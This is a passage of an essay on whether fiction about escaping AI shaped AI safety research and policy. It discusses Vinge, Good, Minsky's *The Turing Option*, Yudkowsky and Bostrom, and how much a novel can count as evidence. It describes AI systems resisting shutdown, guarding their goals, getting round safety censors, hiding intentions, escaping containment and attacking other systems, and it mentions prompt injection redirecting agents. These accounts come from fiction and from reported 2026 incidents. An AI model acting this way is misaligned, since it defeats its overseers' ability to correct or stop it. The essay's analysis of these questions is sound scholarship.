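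P-1 needs storage on every computer it captures, while Xerxes only has to change the goals of agents that other people have already installed and pay to run. Real agents read web pages and messages as part of their work, and instructions hidden in the text sometimes redirect them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A page of instructions is a few thousand bytes long, so even a 1977 telephone line could carry it easily.

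A weakness of this method is that an agent redirected by a stranger's message may later obey someone else's, including its owner's. P-1 controls its hosts completely because it replaces the supervisor, whereas Xerxes would have to keep persuading agents that still have their original instructions, and some would probably refuse.

The Townhall columnist finished the book on 24 July 2026, the day news of OpenAI's escaped models broke, and recognized the novel's premise in the company's account. The escape matches, but the takeover of other agents matches less well, because OpenAI's agents recruited one another through a shared message board and were all working on versions of the same assignment.

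Xerxes also differs from P-1 in remaining under its creator's control. The columnist calls this the good news, but it is not obviously good. P-1 acts for its own reasons, and Gregory can sometimes change its mind. If Xerxes does what it is told, reasoning with it is useless, and anyone who wants to stop it has to deal with the head of Intelligenics Labs, whom the columnist describes as having every known fault of the technology billionaire and no redeeming qualities.

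## Did these stories influence people who work on AI?

Shoch and Hupp named the Xerox worm after the one in John Brunner's novel, but they already had the idea when a colleague pointed out the resemblance. Claims that a story inspired a technology often weaken when someone checks the order of events. A resemblance alone proves little, because novelists and researchers live through the same events and often read each other's work. Better evidence comes from asking researchers what they read, tracing an idea from a story to a paper, and looking at fiction that researchers have written.

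### What researchers say they read

For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022) interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with earlier evidence. They concluded that literature plays a part in six areas of the field. Dillon (2022) gives examples in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*.

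| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | A team working on network technology read *Neuromancer* and began to think about a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be a real Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist |
| Community | A research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Explaining research | Researchers bring up films such as *The Terminator* in order to say how little they resemble the science |
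| Ethics | One researcher thinks about minds with the help of Andrei Tarkovsky's films, and another values *Madame Bovary* |
| Possible futures | Banks's Culture novels serve as a model of where the research might lead |

None of these examples concerns containment. *Neuromancer* describes many barriers against AI, but the team that read it took away thoughts about an interface, and the researcher who described this said the book had not supplied the team's research ideas. Dillon also mentions wider evidence that cyberpunk, particularly Vinge's *True Names*, influenced work on virtual reality. Those readers were evidently more interested in the warlocks' shared world than in the Mailman.

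The study is a pilot, and twenty people in one country can't show how common any of this is. Even if twenty randomly chosen researchers all said that no story had affected their views on containment, as many as 14 percent of all researchers could still plausibly say otherwise. Interviews also depend on people knowing what influenced them, and a favourite book is easier to remember than a dull manual that mattered more. Dillon is concerned about who gets left out. The stories that researchers share seem to be mostly by white Anglo-American men, so a shared taste for them may help some people into the field and put others off.

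Fiction can also affect researchers who don't care for it, because the public has seen the films and asks them about it. The films may also have given the field a goal, though no method of reaching it. McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, quotes the computer scientist Hector Levesque as saying that AI is about getting computers to "behave the way they do in the movies", and suspects that he meant it.

Literature outside science fiction can also influence people who work on AI. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that reading literature influenced Simon's life and work.

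Dillon considers documented cases of direct influence very rare. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite, the usual example, in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. But his fictional space elevator directly influenced Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI. Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, without success, to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

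### Good's advice about science fiction

The evidence for influence is better for I. J. Good than for most, because the 1965 essay that made the intelligence explosion famous explicitly mentions science fiction. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he added, and then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one.

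The remark is easy to miss because people who quote the passage may leave it out. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, ends its quotation at the sentence before the remark. It then makes a similar point, that threatening machines were once found only in science fiction.

Good clearly read science fiction and thought it had something to offer, but it is much less clear that he got the idea of an intelligence explosion from it. According to a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), the mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to outstrip people and at some stage take control, and Good used the word "explosion" in 1959 for what happens once a machine can design a better machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) discusses the machine that won't build its own replacement, without mentioning a story.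 His solution is to let the machine improve itself, for instance by getting bigger. The story he mentioned in 1965 may have given him the problem, or he may have come across the story later and liked it as an illustration.

The 1962 essay also contains the central event of *Colossus*, four years before the novel. Good imagines that America and Russia build the first two ultraintelligent machines, which hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. Nobody needs to plan how they will communicate, because they will suggest a method themselves. Good cheerfully writes "Oracles of the world unite!" and sees the merger as a possible route to world government.

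Good's account came before Jones's, so he did not borrow the idea from Jones, and there is no evidence that Jones borrowed it from him. They could have reached it separately, since anyone who imagined a giant American computer in the early 1960s could easily go on to imagine a Russian one, and then the two communicating. Good and Jones disagreed about whether people would like the result.

Even an unusual shared detail does not always show influence. Good says the human cerebral cortex has ten billion neurons, and Heinlein's Mannie gives the same number for the whole brain in 1966. The figure was widely known, so Heinlein didn't need to get it from Good. Good also writes that future electronic components will work about a million times as fast as a neuron, and Vinge's imaginary prisoner thinks a million times faster than its keepers. A million is a round number that two writers could easily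 choose independently.

### From a chimpanzee to a research field

Vernor Vinge is the best-documented link between fiction and AI safety. In notes for a talk to a computing conference, Vinge (2005) lists "Bookworm, Run!", his story about Norman the chimpanzee, among fictional treatments of amplified intelligence. He dates his public case for the singularity to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, followed by his 1993 essay, which includes a bibliography of related fiction. He had been writing about minds joined to computers for nearly two decades before the *Omni* piece.

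Vinge presented the essay at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who also wrote about superhuman machines, put a copy on his website, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited the essay in early papers on the risks of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has said that he decided on his life's work as a teenager, after reading one of Vinge's notes in the story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. In the early 2000s, he also ran a role-play in which one person played a confined AI and another played its gatekeeper.

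Vinge's influence on Yudkowsky is real and directly concerns containment. But influence ran in both directions between fiction and science. Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge, a novelist, whose essay draws partly on Good, a statistician who had recommended science fiction. Many later writers then used the idea in their fiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

Yudkowsky's account also shows only how he became interested in the question. A person can discover a problem through fiction and then work on it with arguments that don't depend on the fiction. The fiction may still affect which problems seem urgent. Somebody who starts with Vinge is likely to worry early about an AI that becomes more intelligent than the people controlling it, and perhaps later about a model that does careless damage while trying to pass a test.

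### Minsky's robot and its off switch

Minsky's novel *The Turing Option* (1992) started as a way to publicise a theory. He wrote it with an old friend, the science fiction writer Harry Harrison. According to a note by Minsky (1992), Harrison admired *The Society of Mind*, Minsky's book on how a mind could arise from many simple parts, and suggested that a novel would bring its ideas to more people. Minsky said he didn't have the right talents. They agreed that Harrison would draft the action and Minsky would supply the technical material. Their hero, the programmer Brian Delaney, suffers a serious brain injury, which let them explain the theory while a surgeon repairs his mind.

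SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin* describes the resulting novel as a melodramatic technothriller. Harrison and the editor cut two less melodramatic chapters by Minsky because they slowed the story down. Minsky firmly disagreed at the time but later decided the two were right. He published the cut chapters with a note, and they contain an unusually careful account of how a machine might come to resist its maker.

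In these chapters, Brian is testing a robot called Robin, which keeps getting stuck in the middle of a game of chess. One part of its program detects that play has stopped and adds a top-level goal to let nothing interfere with chess. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin pushes him away with a hand made of thousands of tiny fingers and cuts his arm. His second attempt works only because by then Robin is so busy writing programs to defend itself that its arm moves too slowly for anyone to see.

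Hogan's scientists had to give Spartacus a survival instinct before it would fight for its power supply. Robin has no such instinct, but it has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess while it is off. AI safety researchers now treat this as a general problem, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

Brian's friend Ben suggests a rule like Asimov's First Law, so Brian installs a censor that checks each action for possible harm. It stops Robin from connecting the off switch to a high-voltage line. Robin then welds a metal plate over the switch before connecting the line. Because the plate covers the switch, the censor no longer flags it as dangerous, and Brian nearly electrocutes himself when he prises the plate off.

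Brian makes the censor cleverer by giving it access to the rest of Robin's reasoning. The censor can then also foresee harm from negligence, so it has Robin blunt every tool in the laboratory, cut the electrical cables into short pieces and fuse all the hard objects into one mass that nobody could wield as a club. Robin welds down the welding machine last. A few days later, Robin solves a crime but won't reveal the answer in case it upsets Ben. When Ben insists, Robin erases the file, and then all its other files, because any of them might cause somebody pain. Brian concludes that "simple commandments just don't work" on machines this clever.

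A copy of some of Brian's instincts finally helps Robin learn what hurts Brian, and then what would hurt other people. This is a little too convenient, since plenty of people know what hurts others and do it anyway. But Minsky doesn't treat it as a full solution. After two days of learning at ten thousand times human speed, or about 55 years for Robin, it stops moving. It has put all its goals where it can't change them, because it fears that further learning would change its values.

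By 1992, a leading AI researcher had described a machine that protects its off switch, gets round a safety rule in two steps and guards its goals against revision. These scenes were probably not a source of later safety research, because people who bought the novel never saw them. The influence seems to have run mostly from programming to fiction, since Robin's troubles with priorities and endless loops are exaggerated versions of problems programmers meet at work.

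Minsky also advised Stanley Kubrick, for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on whether a talking, sentient computer would be plausible by 2001. Hogan told Truesdale (1993), in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, that the film led him to become a novelist. Hogan, who then sold computers to scientists, complained so much about its ending that his colleagues told him to write something better, and he bet them that he could get it published. Truesdale adds that when Hogan explained an idea about virtual reality for a later novel, *Realtime Interrupt*, Minsky paced the living room and exclaimed that it might just work. Hogan's acknowledgement to Minsky in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* suggests some earlier help, but it doesn't establish that any particular part of the Janus experiment came from Minsky.

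### Stories written to persuade

Some recent writers have used fiction openly to argue about AI, as Tegmark did with the Omegas in *Life 3.0*. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern Branwen set out to describe a hard takeoff, in which a machine goes from ordinary to unstoppable within days or hours, using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them bigger. He links the story's events to research papers. His stated aim is to "stretch your imagination" and make the machine learning of 2022 look strange again.

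In the story, a researcher at a company called MoogleBook repeats an automated search for better learning programs because a reviewer wants error bars on a result. One run produces a far more capable model. It has read about an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips, begins to act as that character would, and escapes. The summary *Clippy²* explains that the story's world has already had one alarming AI incident and agreed on rules to prevent another, but competition keeps the research going.

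Some readers checked the references, as invited. One took them seriously as support for the plot but could not work out what they were meant to support. Another found that a passage about their own field ignored a slowdown of about 100,000 times, and asked why anyone should trust the parts about neural networks. This reader admitted that the omission did not settle whether a hard takeoff is possible.

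A commenter discussing a reply titled *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* raised a more damaging objection. The commenter found it somewhat implausible that one engineer would train such a model in a world without many other specialised ones. A large model built only to find security flaws should find them better than an equally large general one, and defenders could use it to fix those flaws first. The story therefore needs some reason, perhaps safety rules in its own world, why nobody else has built anything comparable. Branwen's references show that the parts of the plot exist, but the escape's success depends on what systems everyone else has at the time.

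Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read. Sable hides its intentions, gets a copy of itself out and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events will happen this way. They compare the situation to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. They include the story for readers who can't imagine any way a computer could kill everyone.

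The blogger Scott Alexander, who shares much of the authors' worry, thought the Sable chapters read like needlessly dramatic science fiction because a new technique suddenly makes the AI much more capable. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its case relies on a sudden leap in ability that the authors hardly argue for. These complaints about the story are fair, but they are less effective against the chess comparison, which needs only an opponent much stronger than you, however slowly it got there. Still, the chess comparison leaves out that a slower rise would give people time to test weaker versions and learn from them.

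Max Harms wrote *Crystal Society* (2016) before becoming a researcher at MIRI. In the novel, several artificial minds with different goals share one robot body, and the narrator, Face, wants people to know and admire it. Readers see from Face's thoughts that it can be charming and attentive without caring about anyone. Sawyer's Webmind has a similar manner, but the delegates who hear its speech to the United Nations can't see its thoughts.

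Harms's *Red Heart* (2025) is closer to his research, which is about corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. In the novel, a secret Chinese project tries to build a powerful AI called Yunna with this disposition. Yunna's makers are trying to avoid what goes wrong with Robin. But a machine that accepts correction is only as safe as the people who correct it, which is a serious problem when they work for a government that wants to win a race. Harms already had the theory and wrote the novel to see how it might play out, so there is little point in asking whether the novel influenced him as a researcher.

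### A film and a directive

The influence of *WarGames* (1983) on the US government is better documented than any novel's influence on AI research. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer by accident and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer controls the country's missiles and keeps trying to win after he has stopped playing.

Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct President Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*. The film opened on 3 June, and Reagan watched it the following night. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot in detail to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"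 A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security, which warned that foreign powers were already breaking into American computers.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. The case is strong because Reagan asked a question about the film, and officials' work to answer it led to a document he signed.

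In 1967, well before the film, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the military, had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer with outside connections and roam about in it. Few people in power paid attention. While writing the film, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes worried that the military surely kept its computers off the public telephone lines. They asked Ware, who had helped design software for the real air-defence computer. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open. He said the only completely secure computer was one "that no one can use".

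Donald Latham, the main author of the directive, was a longtime friend of Ware's and already knew about these warnings. As a former NSA analyst, he also knew that the agency was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that others could do the same to the United States. Through the film, the president heard an expert's warning that had not reached him in the sixteen years since Ware wrote it down. Latham and others might eventually have got a directive without the film, but probably not in 1984.

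Reagan's question and the directive were about people breaking into computers, as the boy in the film does with his modem, and not about a computer that misunderstands its job and controls missiles. The directive also caused an argument because it put the NSA in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's. Congress overrode it by passing a law sponsored by Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who did not want a spy agency to have access to Americans' computers.

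## Can a novel be evidence about containment?

*WarGames* prompted Ronald Reagan to ask a question, but the evidence came from General Vessey's later report on the military's actual computers. People can be tempted to skip that check. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, several writers cited a novel that seemed to have predicted it. Critics, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much evidence such a resemblance provides.

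### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky chose his career after reading Vinge, yet he made the best-known case against learning about AI from stories. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. He set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in October 2007.

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In symbols, where "novels" stands for the existence of all the escape novels:

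new odds that confinement fails = old odds × P(novels | confinement fails) / P(novels | confinement holds)

Novelists would write about machines that escape whether real confinement nearly always failed or nearly always held, because a machine that stays confined makes a dull novel. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so these novels barely change the odds that real confinement fails.

Yudkowsky makes one small exception, since an author's choices may reflect what the author expects. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody argued that Vinge did not think brain-computer links would add much to intelligence, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was defending a fictional character as if he were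 real, instead of considering what Vinge's choices might show about Vinge's expectations.

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Roger Williams sped up the AI's leap for the sake of the plot. He did not expect a real machine to get nearly so far, so anyone who took the novel as his forecast would have had his opinion backwards.

Yudkowsky is at least as worried about how stories affect people's attention. In a game of twenty questions, the answers can identify one object among about a million. Eighteen good answers leave only about four candidates, so nearly all the questions are spent reaching that shortlist. Somebody who begins by asking whether AI will behave like Colossus has shortlisted one possibility without any of that narrowing, and may never consider less memorable ones.

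Films also shape the questions people ask about AI, such as who will win the war. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky recalls that at first every article about her institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it.

Few people believe these films, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. He thinks people treat a film more like a case from history, as if its events had happened on another planet much like ours, and then argue about whether history will repeat itself.

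In 2002, Nick Bostrom named a related error "good-story bias". If novels and films shape our sense of what is plausible, we will overrate the likelihood of futures that make a good plot. Bostrom suggested that films rarely show humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and no successors, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He noted that such an end may still be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors.

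Bostrom's remedy is to give dull hypotheses more credence and exciting ones less. He thought this correction might raise the estimated total risk of extinction, because it would include disasters too dull for a film. For containment, one dull hypothesis is that the machine stays where it is, and another is that it gets out and nobody notices. Anthropic's models did much the same as the second in 2026, and the company found out only when it searched its old test runs.

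### Six steps at 70 percent

A plot also has to be specific, and each specific event is another chance for the forecast to fail. If a hypothetical novel's plot requires six independent events, each with a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is about 12 percent.

| Step | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|
| A company builds a machine clever enough to escape | 70% |
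| The company relies on a sealed room to hold it | 49% |
| An engineer connects it to a network | 34% |
| Its ability jumps | 24% |
| It gets past the monitoring | 17% |
| It spreads before anyone can switch it off | 12% |

If a plot needs *n* independent steps that each have probability *p*, the chance of the whole plot is *pⁿ*. With six steps at 0.7 each, that is about 0.12, so the plot fails about seven times in eight even though each step is more likely than not.

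Readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail, because each detail helps to explain the others. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion was only one possible cause of a suspension.

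A forecaster can give probabilities or say "I don't know", but a novelist can't do either. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boarding an alien ship carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent.

Forecasts written as stories have the same problem. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI as a series of dated events. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it a work of fiction and complains that it relies more on narrative technique than on forecasting. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang says that the narrative detail makes it hard to tell which claims the forecasters would stand behind.

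Huang's complaint is more useful, because a thriller can still contain a good forecast. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion begins when AI speeds up AI research. METR has since found such a speed-up at Anthropic, though not an explosion. A reader in 2025 needed some way to tell that claim apart from fictional details such as the president's state of mind.

The 12 percent figure depends on the steps being independent, which they seldom are in a well-made plot. If the first step has a 70 percent chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole plot has a 41 percent chance. A novelist who makes each event lead to the next may therefore write a story that is more likely as well as more convincing.

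The arithmetic also applies to only one story, and a disaster that could happen in many ways may be likely even if each way is unlikely. If ten independent stories each had a 12 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one did would be 71 percent. Real stories would overlap, since somebody has to build a capable machine in all of them. If the ten stories share that first step, the figure drops to 59 percent, and adding more stories could never raise it above 70 percent, the probability of the first step itself.

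Before July 2026, for example, any sensible person would have thought it very unlikely that agents would escape from OpenAI's test exactly as they did and attack Hugging Face for the reason they did. It was much more likely that some agent would somehow escape from some test, and a person who dismissed each particular story as unlikely would have missed this.

### Stories as rehearsals

The case for fiction begins with the fact that nobody has a complete list of the escape routes. The philosopher Huw Price thinks the kind of imagination used in science fiction is likely to be extremely important for understanding how wide the range of possible futures is. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Price, then academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares AI with a self-driving car. The car's designers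 want it to get safely from A to B. With AI in general, Price says, "we don't know where B is", and we have very little idea what the possible destinations are.

Price also mentions King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice as famous fictional versions of the modern problem of a powerful system with a badly specified goal. Anyone who hears the legend of Midas can see what is wrong with wishing for everything you touch to turn to gold, but the legend does not make it more likely that a machine will do what its owner asked instead of what its owner wanted. The argument still holds without Midas, so it meets Yudkowsky's demand that people argue an issue in its own right.

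Stories are most useful for testing general claims about safety. Dill assumes that Vulcan 3 knows only what people tell it, and Wescott assumes that a machine can't stop anyone from cutting its power by hand. One possible exception, even a very unlikely one, refutes such a claim. Engineers designing a barrier want to know about unlikely exceptions because a capable machine may look for them.

A fictional exception to a claim about containment refutes the claim only if it could really happen, and a novelist's word isn't enough to show that it could. Hogan's repair drones meet this condition, since a machine with movable tools could obviously mend a cable. The lightning from a clear sky that fuses the switch in Fredric Brown's "Answer" does not, because the story gives us no reason to think a computer could cause it.

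Price's colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose interview Templeton World Charity Foundation published with Price's, is more wary. He says that a film needs a protagonist and a story arc, and that concentrating on the *Terminator* films locks people into a small set of scenarios that may not be the realistic ones. He describes an AI workshop where a red team played out a disaster while a blue team suggested ways to block it. A novelist plays both teams, so Forbin can try only the countermeasures that Jones thought of, and Jones needed them to fail.

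Even so, writing a story can force people to think through details that a general discussion would skip. Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, calls this "speculative specificity". Finn asks, for example, whether an imaginary gadget has to be plugged in and what happens if somebody drops toast into it. Such questions lead to second- and third-order consequences. Leinster worked out a lot by asking what else would stop if somebody shut down the tank.

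In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin surveys tools, mostly from the humanities, for thinking about AI's future. Avin says that none can reliably predict it, but that they can widen the range of futures people consider, reduce surprises and provide a common language. The historian Niall Ferguson goes further in *AI’s Future Looks More Like Sci-Fi Than History*, saying that nobody can hope to understand AI's potential impact without reading science fiction. He reports that Elon Musk has traced his own ideas on the subject to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Musk's example is an odd recommendation for science fiction, because a very powerful man taking his picture of the future from one novelist is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

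Reading novels for hypotheses is safer, provided somebody then tests them. In the journal *Nature* in August 2025, Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon described a way to do this, called "science fiction science". Researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, give participants different versions of it, and measure how they behave. Naked Capitalism's *Science Fiction Science and Artificial Intelligence in Our Future* (2025) introduces the method to general readers.

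The method would work well for studying gatekeepers. An experimenter could have volunteers play the gatekeeper, vary what the machine offers them and count how many give in. Yudkowsky's role-play was a rough version of this, with too few games and no controlled comparison. The replays of the British incident, in which researchers changed what Mythos 5 had learned about its target, used the same logic with the model as the subject.

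A danger's appearance in novels is also no reason to dismiss it. If novelists would write about escapes whether or not confinement works, their books are not evidence either way. H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that reviewers would call a sober probability impossible as soon as somebody put it in a tale. More than a century later, *Nature* published an editorial calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk not constructive, and Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*. Calling a danger a narrative does not help anyone decide whether it is real.

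### Stories about something else

Many critics think both sides misread the fiction, because its machines stand for people or institutions. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a film about household robot slaves whose hero has to overcome his prejudice against them. On this reading, the film is about how people treat other people, and it gives no reason to think about our relationship to future robots.

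The history of the genre supports this. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots revolt, and is based on a Czech word for forced labour. *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, traces stories about intelligent machines back to ancient Greece, and Dihal's chapter covers AI, slavery and revolt.

The containment novels fit the pattern well. Hogan's planners name their machine after a rebel slave, and Heinlein's Mike conspires with the inmates of a penal colony. Colossus is a good picture of nuclear deterrence, which both governments built for safety and neither could leave. A family company owns Wintermute, and outsiders can't tell the AI's decisions from the company's.

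Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, has argued for this approach in several places. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads the film *Ex Machina* as a story about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world. Taken literally, the film is a containment-failure story in which a robot that looks like a young woman tricks a visitor into helping her escape from a locked house.

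In a longer 2021 article, Hermann explains that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not technology assessment. Writers give AI humanlike feelings and independence to make the drama work, whatever the technology can do. Hermann adds that people who take these fictional machines literally overlook the real dangers, such as governments and companies using AI to score, exploit and watch people.

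Those dangers are real, but by late 2026 the list looks too short. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted with some independence, which Hermann had treated mainly as a dramatic device. They were not humanoid or, as far as anyone knows, conscious, and they were not carrying out a plan of OpenAI's.

Other critics blame the industry for the literal reading. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, says that AI scientists sold Stanley Kubrick a story during the making of *2001*, and that companies are still trying to turn fiction into science while sea levels rise. Finn (2026) returns to labour in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Finn thinks intelligence is in the eye of the beholder, which becomes harmful when the beholder is an employer and a machine has just taken over a worker's job. Ursula K. Le Guin, quoted in The Magazine, thought it a mistake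 to "confuse imagination with extrapolation".

Reading these books as metaphors explains only part of them. Vinge argued in a nonfiction essay that confinement would fail, so he plainly meant the idea literally, and Hogan set out to write about computers more accurately than Kubrick had. A story can also have two subjects, so *Colossus* may be about deterrence and still contain a sound point about giving a machine sole control of a weapon.

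Reading a confined machine as a metaphor is most useful for showing which parts of a novel to distrust. If the machine stands for a slave or a prisoner, it will want to be free because people in that position do. That wish comes from the metaphor rather than from the author's knowledge of computers, and the investigators of 2026 did not find it in the models that got out. The escape routes, such as an opening that the keepers needed for something else, depend much less on what the machine stands for.

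### Scoring the prophets

Another defence of fiction is that it has already been right. Yu tested this in November 2026, though finding a story that predicted AI was not the main aim, since Yu agrees with Le Guin that science fiction describes more than it predicts. Yu listed fifteen features of how people actually built and used AI, then scored famous stories from 0 to 5 on each. Five features concern how AI was built, such as what it learned from, six concern what it could do, including how uneven its abilities were, and four concern how it reached people and changed their lives.

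| Work | Yu's total out of 100 | Building (out of 10) | Abilities (out of 10) | Use (out of 10) | Total if the three parts count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 65 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 67 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 62 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 60 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 61 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
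| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 61 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 60 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 60 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 63 |

Chiang's novella comes first because it is about work. Trainers at the company Blue Gamma spend years teaching digital creatures. After the company fails, two former employees have to find money to keep the creatures running.

Heinlein is included partly for a scene about jokes. Mannie sorts examples from Mike's file of more than eleven thousand into groups such as "funny once" so that Mike can work out the rule. A friend named Wyoh grades the same batches, and when she and Mannie disagree, Mike tends to side with her. Developers now train language models on human ratings in a similar way, and the models can likewise learn to produce answers that please the raters.

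Small changes in scoring could reorder the works below first place. Yu's totals fit a formula in which building counts for about 40 percent, abilities for 35 and use for 25. With those weights, one more point on a feature adds between 1.2 and 1.6 to a total, and only two points separate second place from fifth. If the three parts counted equally, *Avogadro Corp* would move from fifth among these works to second. Another reader would probably agree that Chiang belongs near the top but might rank the others quite differently.

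Yu also chose the features after seeing how things turned out, and the scoring has no extra penalty for wrong predictions. The scores therefore measure how much of what happened appears in a book, but not what share of the book's predictions came true. For example, Yu mentions that the ship's mind in *Aurora* runs partly on a quantum computer, but has no column for counting this as a false prediction.

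The scores don't help with the question of containment, because none of the fifteen features concerns whether people can confine a machine. In *Avogadro Corp*, a program that words e-mails to get the sender's desired reply starts protecting its own future and collecting computing power. Yu credits Hertling with recognising the value of behavioural data and depicting software that acts through a company's systems, but even a perfect score would not be evidence of whether such a program could escape its owners.

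Anyone judging a list of successful predictions also has to account for forgotten books. Suppose a thousand novelists each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, about eleven of them would get nine or ten right. Readers would rediscover those eleven and publishers would reprint them, while the other 989 stayed out of print. A reader who saw only the eleven would conclude that novelists have remarkable foresight.

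Journalists do this with single interviews as well as with large collections of books. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) celebrates Clarke's 1964 prediction that machines would start to think and eventually outthink their makers. In the same interview, Clarke expected people to develop intelligent servants from apes, dolphins and whales, which the article mentions only briefly.

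Authors have the same difficulty with their own work. Chen Qiufan, who wrote the stories in *AI 2041* (2021), reviewed them four years later in SHINE's *Tomorrow is today*. Chen finds the broad trends largely right, concedes that newer methods have replaced some of the technical trends, and now expects most of the book's ideas to be realised by about 2030. Admitting that the dates were too cautious counts in Chen's favour, but few people would want an author to be the only judge of their own predictions.

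The solution is to grade a forecaster's whole record. Luu did this for well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions* and found that Ray Kurzweil's predictions were 7 percent accurate. Novelists might do no better, but the experts who write nonfiction have set a low standard. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another.

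Nobody seems to have graded the escape novels this way. A fair test would take every novel about a thinking computer from, say, the 1970s, including those in which the machine stays confined or breaks down. Several readers who did not know which books had become famous would list each book's claims about confinement, then count how many proved right and how many proved wrong.

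## Do stories about escaping AI change the AI systems trained on them?

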